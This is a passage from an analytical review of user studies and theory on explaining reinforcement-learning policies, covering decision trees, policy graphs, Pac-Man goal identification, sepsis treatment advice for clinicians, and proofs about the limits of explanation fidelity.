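Seeing a crash worsened people's attitude towards the car but did not significantly change their predictions or their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. The crash may also have reduced trust, but the trust ratings did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion. A worse attitude is a reasonable response to a crash, but both cars had the same policy, so people who saw the successful run were judging that policy from more favourable evidence.

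### How far the result extends

The policy had seven tests, and each person answered four questions about it. A diagram might lose its advantage with the drones' trees, which have about 1,800 tests, because nobody could take in the whole diagram at once. The participants were also online workers who had nothing at stake and used the explanation for a few minutes.

Nobody answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of any improvement came from watching the clips again. The comparison between forms of explanation is more reliable because everyone had the same second attempt.

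Participants could also look at the explanation while they predicted, so the test measured how well they could use it as a reference. That would suit an engineer with a manual but not a driver who has to anticipate the car from memory. A sentence that is harder to consult might still be easier to remember. Narayan, unusually, tested people again a day or so later, but compared ways of practising with examples rather than forms of explanation.

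Prior knowledge may also matter. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose driving because most people already have expectations about it, which an explanation can correct. Narayan, by contrast, replaced mud with yellow squares so that participants couldn't guess the robot's priorities from what they knew about mud. A familiar setting makes a test more realistic, but it also lets people predict correctly without using the explanation.

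### Tracing a policy by hand

An earlier experiment by Silva and colleagues also favoured trees. They gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network. A decision list is a tree in which one answer to each test leads directly to an action and the other leads to the next test. For each policy, participants worked out by hand what it would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

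Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 in each case). The paper reports no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether people got more answers right with a tree, since following the wrong branch quickly would also lower the average time.

The three policies also behaved differently. The tree earned an average return of 499.5 out of a possible 500, while the list earned 414.4. For the network, the researchers simplified the weights and removed the activation functions, the steps that let a network compute more than weighted sums, which made the arithmetic bearable. Participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it. The network still did worse in the comparison despite this simplification, which is convincing evidence that people would rather follow a few tests than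 do a page of sums. The comparison doesn't show whether they understood the tree or the list better.

### Labels on a policy graph

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, tested a diagram of how an agent moves between situations. Their system takes up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states together. Each group is a circle, and arrows between the circles show which action the agent takes and how likely it is to end up in each of the other groups.

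The system then labels each circle using facts written by a person, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right slowly" for the mountain car. It uses a fact if that fact holds in a large enough share of the group's states. It joins facts with "or" if they can't both be true or only sometimes occur together. This ensures that most circles get some description, but it also produces labels such as "cart is either moving left or right", which rule out very little.

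The main user study in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) had 163 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each saw a single frame of the mountain car, and most also saw one of three graphs. Participants first had to find the circle that matched the frame. They then learned the right answer and predicted the car's next action.

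| Graph | People | Right circle | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Without labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| With pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS, with labels | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstracts of both papers report 80 percent correct interpretation with CAPS and 10 percent with the next best graph. The detailed results in the 2023 paper support a smaller but still large and statistically significant difference, 70 percent against 16 percent.

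People without a graph had an accuracy of 3 percent, far below the roughly one third expected from guessing among three actions. They evidently had a definite but wrong expectation, presumably that the car should push towards the flag. The researchers chose the task because the agent's behaviour is counterintuitive. The graph without labels raised accuracy to 28 percent, but that is no better than guessing, so it may only have made people doubt their first idea.

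The labels clearly helped people find the right circle, since only one person in 39 managed it without them. The rest of the gain is harder to attribute to the labels alone. People with CAPS were also much better at predicting the action, even though everyone knew the right circle by then. The three graphs came from methods that grouped the states differently and varied in fidelity, so CAPS may also have had clearer arrows or more useful groups. Isolating the effect of the labels would require repeating the test with them removed from the CAPS graph.

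A graph can also be the wrong form for a question. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a table of which agents do which tasks and a list of rules about task order than with a separate graph for each agent. They had to compare the graphs to work out how the agents cooperated, whereas the table and rules showed this directly.

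### Naming an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat power pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of an agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

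All 100 participants, recruited online, answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. They also rated each kind from 1 to 5 for how easy it made the task and how well it helped them understand the goal. Random guessing would give the right answer 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Right goal | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
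| Text and chart of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People did reliably better than guessing only with the video. With the forecast of rewards, they were right 50.5 percent of the time when the agent's goal was losing a life, but averaged about 30 percent for the other three goals. The agent that aimed to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign.

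The saliency maps misled people. For all four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. People apparently assumed that the agent would look at what they themselves would look at if they had that goal, which is the kind of storytelling that Atrey and colleagues warned about.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as helpful as the video for understanding the goal, but they were right about half as often with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest, though it had the second-highest accuracy. With the video, accuracy rose from 31 percent among "unconfident" answers to 60 percent among "very confident" ones. With the sentence, only 21 percent of "very confident" answers were right.

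The video showed several steps of behaviour while the sentence gave only one action, so this study doesn't show that video is a better form than text. A sentence describing the same steps might have done as well. The study also asked only four questions per explanation and had no attention checks during the main survey, and some participants said they were confused. Towers and colleagues add that their agents sometimes played badly, which would make any goal harder to recognise.

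### Different tests of understanding

How well an explanation scores depends heavily on the test. The sentence stating the next action would get a nearly perfect score in a forward simulation test, because it contains the answer. It was barely better than guessing for naming the goal, since an agent may move left to eat a dot, to escape a ghost or to run into one. Conversely, in studies by Anderson, Septon and their colleagues, reward bars made an agent's priorities clearer but did not reliably improve predictions of its next move.

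Even tests of prediction require different skills. Silva and colleagues' participants started from a list of numbers and only had to follow the explanation's tests. In the CAPS study, participants first had to match a picture to a description, and most of those using the other graphs failed at this step. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had to judge the positions of moving cars in a video and then predict a sequence of actions, so they could read the tree correctly and still get the answer wrong.

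None of these studies asked people to find a fault in a policy, although debugging is one of the main reasons for explaining policies. Finding a fault requires knowing what the agent does and recognising that it should do something else. A person could use the driving tree to predict that the car will hit the one in front without noticing which of the seven tests causes the collision.

The agent that tried to lose a life comes closest to such a test, because its behaviour would look like a serious fault to anyone who wanted it to win. When participants saw only its next action, they seemed reluctant to suspect that this was its goal. Across all four agents, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, though each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent has a sensible aim. If so, an explanation that leaves room for interpretation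 is especially weak for debugging, because readers will tend to assume the agent is competent.

Feeling that one understands an agent is different from understanding it. In a second study of CAPS, students used a tool to ask what would happen if the agent started somewhere else. For the mountain car, 21 of 44 became more confident that they understood the agent, and 8 became less confident. When asked how many steps the car would need, those whose confidence rose were 95 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for those whose confidence fell. Confidence and accuracy can therefore go together, perhaps because these students, unlike the people in the study of goals, could test their ideas and see the results.

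Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that ratings alone are insufficient and recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, using tasks suited to its purpose and audience. The evidence supports them, but preferences still matter because people can refuse to use an explanation they dislike. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants ignored the text and relied on the video, so the text's perfect fidelity did not help that participant.

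One response, which Tambwekar and Gombolay favour, is to personalise the form of the explanation. They cite a 2024 study by Silva and others in which an assistant chose explanations for each user. People followed bad advice significantly more often when the assistant considered only their preferences than when it balanced preference against performance, so giving people the explanations they like best can do harm.

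The alternative is to teach people to use the form that works. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) raised this possibility in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, an earlier version of their paper, but did not test it. Reading a seven-test tree is not difficult, and ten minutes of practice might remove much of the disadvantage that inexperienced people had. It might also change which form they prefer.

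## Domain experts, developers and lay users

In the driving study, experience with computer science affected how much people gained from a decision tree, but almost anyone can judge whether a car is driving well. In other tasks, few people understand both the work and the algorithm. An intensive care doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without knowing how a policy arrived at it, while the developer who trained the policy may not recognise the danger despite understanding every step of the calculation.

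These groups also need explanations for different purposes. A domain expert typically has to decide whether to override a recommendation. A developer has to find faults and trace them to something fixable, such as the reward or the training data. A lay user mainly has to anticipate what the agent will do. If the delivery robot works in a hospital, a ward manager has to decide whether to overrule it when it waits outside a closed door, its developer has to find out why it ignores wet floors, and a visitor has to know which side it will pass on. The visitor only needs to be told that it keeps left, which doesn't help the developer.

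### Twenty-four clinicians and a sepsis adviser

Much of the evidence on domain experts comes from the treatment of sepsis, where doctors often disagree about the right doses of fluids and vasopressors. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for patients in past hospital records, with advice from a learned policy. The policy was a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018). It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it estimates the value of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, and recommends the one with the highest estimate for the next four hours.

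This policy is a table with 750 rows, so an exact description is easy to print. But a row listing the treatment for "group 412" means nothing to a doctor, who needs to know what the patients in that group have in common and why the treatment suits them.

Each clinician treated four patients while thinking aloud. The form of the advice changed from one patient to the next, always in the same order:

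- no advice;
- a sentence giving the recommended doses;
- the sentence and a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in a group;
- the sentence and a chart of five possible treatments, with the policy's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

Sivaraman and colleagues picked moments when the policy's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. For each drug, participants chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

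On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than as a bare sentence (p = 0.018). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001). However, their confidence in the treatment they had just chosen did not differ significantly among the four conditions (p = 0.11). Of the two confidence measures, only clinicians' opinion of the advice's effect clearly changed, although the paper's introduction says that explanations made them more confident in their own decisions.

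The clinicians' decisions changed even less. They matched the policy on both drugs about 42 percent of the time whichever form of advice they saw, and 33 percent of the time with no advice. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference was ten matches versus eight.

The recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud show why a count of matches is a poor measure here. Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns:

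| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts and rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected it as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | They followed at least part of it every time |

In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, the negotiators accepted the recommendation for one drug but not the other. Some accepted a treatment but changed the dose, and others postponed it. One doctor didn't disagree with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours, which a count of matches between decisions and recommendations would record as a rejection.

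This helps explain how the advice could gain credibility without producing agreement. Most clinicians who used it treated it as one more piece of evidence, and two doctors with better evidence can still reach different compromises. Some of those who ignored it had already made up their minds. They were reassured when the advice matched their decision and felt some doubt when it didn't, but they didn't change the treatment in either case.

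The chart of measurements also showed only why the patient belonged to a group, not why that group should get a particular drug. One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart didn't imply that it would, because the measurement had only helped to place the patient in a group, and the recommendation came from the estimates for that group. An explanation that is faithful to one step of the calculation misleads readers who think it covers the whole calculation.

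Clinicians also rated cases 1.08 points more challenging with the chart of treatments than with no advice (p = 0.003), perhaps because the chart gave them more to consider. The charts always came last, so growing familiarity or tiredness may account for some of these differences.

Clinicians could find faults in the policy without any training in machine learning. One said the recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". The policy's dose levels came from dividing up past records, in which most four-hour periods involved little fluid, so its options were far smaller than the doses doctors normally order. Eleven clinicians also wanted information that the policy didn't have. For example, a doctor can raise a patient's legs to see whether more fluid is likely to help. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can't include the result of that test, so a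 doctor may be right to override a recommendation that makes sense given the policy's inputs.

### Does the explanation change the prescription?

Those clinicians chose only a direction for each drug, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors for exact doses. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients from a set of 24. The doctor saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose.

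| Added information | Change in fluids (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommended doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommended doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. The explanation added nothing to the effect of the advice. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group average. Like Sivaraman and colleagues' chart, it therefore explained the grouping and not the dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

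A larger change wouldn't necessarily have been better. A good explanation should lead doctors to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, and these two effects could cancel out in an average. The researchers also included changes in either direction, so a doctor who moved away from the recommended dose counted as influenced. The results therefore show that this explanation didn't make the advice more influential, but they don't show whether it helped doctors decide when to override it.

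The doctors still in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and the consultants rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice.

### Unsafe advice

To test whether doctors override the recommendations they should, researchers need to know which ones are wrong, and in sepsis that is seldom clear. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, avoided this problem by inventing advice that most specialists would consider dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

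Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the study team. Each physician treated six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones. The physicians prescribed doses, saw the recommendation on a large screen, and could then change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

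Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract compares 92 percent with 29 percent, but the 92 percent also includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, while the 29 percent includes only recommendations that physicians stopped. If only stopped recommendations are counted, about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones would have gone ahead unless a colleague intervened.

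Stopping a recommendation did not mean that it had no influence. The researchers measured influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who plans to give 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres towards the recommendation, an influence of 0.25. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in influence. A physician can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dose and still adjust their own dose towards it. In at least some scenarios, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which would provide some protection if a senior colleague were available.

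Every recommendation came with four explanations:

- how much better the policy rated it than the alternatives;
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality;
- the five most important measurements;
- the three most influential examples from the training data.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined where the physicians looked. The eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. These 19 fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. The physicians also didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more when the advice was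 unsafe.

This experiment can't show whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. The sample was too small to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely would not have revealed which advice was unsafe. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the 83 percent figure is not evidence for or against them.

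The physicians probably recognised the unsafe advice mainly because the doses were extreme, which they could see without an explanation. Explanations would be more useful when a recommendation looks reasonable but rests on a mistake, such as an old blood test or a misclassified patient. Testing this would require explanations that come from the policy and differ when its reasoning goes wrong.

Ratings again predicted behaviour poorly. Physicians looked at the training examples more than at any other explanation, relative to their size on the screen, yet rated them the least useful. They gave the examples 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and explanations in general 3.2. The examples contained a lot of text, so physicians may have looked at them for longer only because they took longer to read.

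### Three HIV researchers

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, designed PolicyExplainer to give domain experts more control over what they ask. It is meant for people who don't know reinforcement learning. Users can ask why the agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action.

The answers come from a decision tree distilled from the policy. To answer "why", the program shows the conditions on the path to the action. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the conditions for both. For "when", it shows the three paths to the action that cover the most states. It draws each set of conditions as a coloured line through the relevant features.

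One of the policies chooses HIV drugs based on six measurements, including the number of infected cells and the strength of the immune response. Because the measurements can take any value, Mishra and colleagues reduced them to 568 important states and let the tree overfit those states. They report at least 99 percent fidelity for each of their trees. For the HIV policy, this figure applies to the selected states and gives little indication of the tree's fidelity for a patient whose measurements fall between them.

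Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines tried the system over several weeks, with a visualisation specialist operating it for them. All three found it easy to use and understand. One noticed a cluster of similar patients for whom the policy recommended the same drugs, and took this as a sign that the policy had learned something sensible. Another liked asking "why not" because it made them consider other possibilities. The researchers also asked for more labels for people without a computing background, and for confidence values in place of the estimates of return.

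Comments from three HIV researchers can help improve a design by identifying some of its problems, but three people are too few to show that it works for domain experts in general. If a third of all HIV researchers would find the display confusing, three chosen at random would still all find it clear about 30 percent of the time. The researchers also didn't predict the policy's choices, look for a planted fault or decide whether to follow a recommendation, so their approval doesn't show that they understood the policy or would have overridden it at the right times.

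Mishra and colleagues also tested the system on ten graduate students in computer science who had little or no experience of reinforcement learning. All ten preferred it to text from Hayes and Shah's method, which some gave up trying to understand. Here too the evidence was mostly ratings, since the students decided when they had understood an explanation. Their favourite example was a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered one before picking up the next. The system's answers showed that the robot picked up a box only when it was carrying nothing. This is close to what a developer needs, because it explains a puzzling run with a rule that someone can check, though it doesn't show what in the training produced the rule.

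### Unwarranted trust in numbers

The students could program but weren't specialists in the method, so they fall between developers and lay users. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three robots followed the same policy and so made the same moves, but they explained them differently. One used rationale generation to give a reason for each move in ordinary language. Another just stated what it was doing. The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the policy's estimates of return for the available actions and determined its choice.

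Participants judged the robots on qualities such as how intelligent and understandable they were and how much confidence they inspired. The robots behaved identically, so any difference in these judgements had to come from the explanations.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified, and the group with a background in AI was more prone to this. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, describes how their reasons differed. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand the numbers they saw. People without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

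The numbers were real, and they were more closely tied to the policy than the sentences were, because the robot chose the action with the highest value. But without labels, viewers couldn't tell which action each number belonged to, and even labels wouldn't have shown why one action was worth more than another. The numbers had high fidelity and very low intelligibility, yet people still found them convincing. Raw output from the policy thus raised the same plausibility problem usually associated with smooth prose that has little to do with the policy.

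The result is also a warning about developers, who are the people most likely to assume that an explanation is clear because it is technical, and who usually decide which explanations everyone else gets. Ehsan and colleagues found that both groups also liked explanations that seemed human, but had different ideas of what made them seem so. A developer's reaction to an explanation is therefore weak evidence of how its users will react. However, the study measured perceptions, not whether either group could predict the robots' behavior or find a fault in them.

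### A chart for specialists and a summary for everyone else

One obvious response is to compute a single explanation and present it in two ways. The forecast of rewards that Towers and colleagues tested with Pac-Man agents came from a method called temporal reward decomposition, which does this. It divides the expected return by time instead of by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = q₀ + q₁ + … + qₙ₋₁ + rest

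Here qᵢ is the discounted reward that the agent expects i steps from now, and the last term covers everything after the first n steps. Suppose the delivery robot expects a return of 9 from either of two corridors. In one, nearly all of it comes from a delivery three steps away. In the other, it comes from a delivery 30 steps away, after a small expected loss at a staircase at step 12. The totals are the same, but the forecasts show when the robot expects gains and losses in each corridor.

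Specialists get the forecast as a chart, and other people get a language model's summary of it. For the second corridor, the summary might be "I expect to make a delivery in about 30 steps." This is accurate and easy to read, but it omits the small loss at step 12, which is probably what a developer would most want to see. A person near the staircase might want to know about it too. What the summary leaves out should therefore depend on what readers have to do, not just on how technical they are.

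There is little evidence that this division works. In the Pac-Man study, everyone saw the text and the chart together, so the results can't show which suited which readers. Testing the division would require giving each version to both specialists and lay users.

### How far to tailor an explanation

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports signs that people with a technical background in computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence they had in the system. Together with the robot and driving studies, this supports some tailoring of explanations to technical background. Adapting them to each person's age, education or personality would go further.

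*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an interactive system that the researchers built to flag inappropriate comments and explain each decision. Few of the users' characteristics were associated with how they engaged with the explanations, how well they understood them or how much they trusted the system, although earlier work had linked gender and education to trust and to the explanations people preferred. Lay users may therefore differ less from one another than designers of personalised explanations assume, at least in ways the designers could measure in advance.

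That study concerned a text classifier, so it offers only suggestive evidence about policies. People might differ more when they have to follow an agent over many steps, since this depends on memory and familiarity with the task. But the sepsis studies suggest something similar for domain experts. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, neither seniority nor years in intensive care seemed to explain which clinicians ignored the advice and which trusted it. In the larger study of prescriptions, doctors' attitudes to AI and years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely they followed the policy.

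It makes more sense to tailor an explanation to the reader's purpose than to the reader's personality. A doctor considering two drugs needs separate reasons for each, whatever the doctor's age or attitude to technology. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest comparing the value of starting both treatments at once with that of starting one after the other. This would take more work than changing the wording for each user, but it would address a choice that many of their clinicians were already considering.

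### Groups with little evidence

Developers probably use policy explanations most often, but experiments seldom test how much the explanations help them. Mishra and colleagues list several visual tools for reinforcement learning specialists, including one that shows an agent's internal memory and another that shows its training, from an overview down to single stages. Experiments should test whether developers with such a tool find more faults, or find them sooner, than developers without it.

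Research on domain experts has focused mostly on intensive care doctors, and the doctors in these studies came from a few hospitals. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited from one large academic hospital system in the United States, and Festor and colleagues advertised mainly within a London hospital group. One of the HIV researchers thought PolicyExplainer could help clinicians in low-income countries, but nobody in that study tested it with them. There is even less evidence outside medicine. Dmitruka and Freivalds' suggestion that grid operators would find their tree easier to audit is reasonable, but it is not based on an experiment with grid operators.

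Most lay participants have been online workers predicting an agent's next move or naming its goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with a harder task. Its 70 participants, 37 of whom got explanations, had to work out which features of an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail while following a recipe. Knowing those features helps someone rearrange a kitchen so that a robot can work in it. A developer would also need to find out why the robot had learned to respond to them.

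People who encounter an agent without having chosen to use it get the least attention, although they may be the ones it harms. A patient can't overrule a sepsis policy but may want to know why the doctor did or didn't follow it. A hospital visitor who meets the delivery robot in a corridor has a second or two to guess which way it will go, and no screen to consult. In nearly all of these experiments, by contrast, people were given an explanation and had time to study it.

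## Whether an explanation may give up fidelity

A hospital visitor with a second to spare can use only an explanation that leaves out nearly everything, but the same explanation might badly mislead an engineer who relied on it. Researchers disagree about how much inaccuracy is acceptable for the sake of simplicity, and two recent papers offer proofs that some inaccuracy is unavoidable.

### What a shorter explanation must get wrong

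Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. A policy that always pushes right has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. A policy that takes an unrelated action in each of a million states has a high one, because no program can be much shorter than a list of the actions. Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated in general. It also depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

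Let f be the policy and g an explanation that also gives an action for every input. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant, Rao's complexity gap theorem is

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

To prove it, suppose g and f gave the same action for every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could be no larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption.

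The proof is sound, but it nearly restates the definition, and it restricts explanations of policies less than it seems to. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on what a policy does, so a network and a tree that always agree on the action have the same complexity. A network with a million weights may compute a one-line rule, as one of Qian and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* networks did by taking the same action at every step. Rao also proves that a function with a short program has an equally short perfect explanation. The theorem does not limit how much rewriting can clarify a policy, since turning a table into an exact tree leaves its Kolmogorov complexity unchanged.

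The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation differs from the policy on at least one input. If a policy has a million inputs, a single difference leaves 99.9999 percent agreement. That difference may occur in a state where two actions are equally good, or in a state the agent can never reach. An exact description only has to match the policy in reachable states, and a program that covers just those may be much shorter. Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because one wrong action in a million may well be negligible.

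Rao makes a much stronger claim about yes-or-no functions chosen at random: with very high probability, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because a program could store three-quarters of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. The argument does hold for explanations up to about 18 percent as long as the table. But a trained policy is usually far from random, because it tends to treat similar states alike.

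A bigger problem is that Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end and then choosing the best move. The program would describe a perfect player exactly, but nobody could use it to predict a move. The remark that Azeem and colleagues' rover is "going in circles" is helpful, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, or to film clips and reward bars, because none of these is a function from states to actions.

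### Long outputs and single actions

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance to the trade-off. They argue that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. They require an interpretable explanation to be short, since people can read and remember only so much.

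For an input x and an output y, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + B + 2 log₂(B + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the system assigns to y given x, and B is the length in bits of an explanation of how the system responds to x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant.

The inequality holds because the explanation can be part of a recipe for the output. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to specify y. For example, an output with a probability of one in eight takes three more bits. The explanation and these extra bits together can't be shorter than the shortest recipe for y, apart from a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends. Averaging the inequality over a task's inputs and correct outputs turns the first term into a standard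 measure of performance, for which lower is better.

Suppose the shortest program that outputs a particular image is a million bits long, and an image generator gives that image a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A completely faithful explanation of how the generator handles this one request needs about 800,000 bits, ignoring the constant. At seven bits per character, that is more than 114,000 characters, the length of a short book.

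For an agent that chooses among four actions, the inequality gives no useful minimum length for the explanation. Two bits are enough to specify one of four actions, so C(y|x) is at most two plus a constant. The constants depend on technical choices such as the programming language and could easily be larger than two bits.

Treating a whole run as one output makes little difference. A list of 1,000 choices among four actions takes 2,000 bits, or fewer than 300 characters. The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can print the output directly. Suzuki and Wang extend their result to global explanations by noting that these must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant. This doesn't raise the minimum much either, so the inequality can't account for the thousands of nodes in some exact trees.

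It may matter more to a developer who wants to understand the network's internals. Suzuki and Wang point out that the output can include the values of internal states. If the network always computes the same values from the same input, Q is 1 and the first term disappears. A faithful explanation then has to be about as long as the shortest program that produces all those values from the input, and that program could be very long.

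Suzuki and Wang conclude that those who govern AI should assume its explanations are always incomplete. They note that a language model with seven billion weights takes up 56 billion bits even at eight bits per weight. At their estimate of reading speed, a person reading day and night would need about 14 years to finish it. But this is the length of one complete description, and a shorter one may exist. They leave for future work what limits apply to nearly faithful explanations and what happens when computing time matters. Their conclusion doesn't hold for every policy, since the mountain-car controller has an exact description of three lines.

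### Replacing the opaque policy

Some policies therefore have short exact descriptions, while others may not. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models from the start instead of opaque ones. In terms of Bewley's dilemma, this means building a readable agent instead of explaining an opaque one. The paper discusses prediction models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, but most of its argument also applies to policies.

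Rudin starts from the claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. This is largely true of policies as well. If an exact tree is small enough to read, there is little need for the network, and if it is too large, it explains little to a person. However, Chang and colleagues' proofs show that an exact tree can be useful even if nobody reads it.

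Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and that people can't trust it if they don't know when it is wrong. The best reply is that a computer can often detect these errors. Zhang and colleagues' system, for instance, withholds its explanation whenever the surrogate tree and the policy disagree. But this check misses cases where the tree chooses the same action as the policy for a different reason.

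Rudin's example of a wrong reason comes from COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the score that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. This objection is more serious than the one about the 10 percent, because it would hold even if the explanation agreed perfectly with the model on the available data.

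Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data made a bigger difference. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for typing errors. If 1 percent of entries are mistyped, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

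This step transfers least reliably to policies. Rudin makes the claim mainly for data with meaningful features, whereas many agents receive only pixels as input. A tree did outperform its network on the power grid, but Ringer and Tokic's tree for the two-legged walker achieved less than half its network's return.

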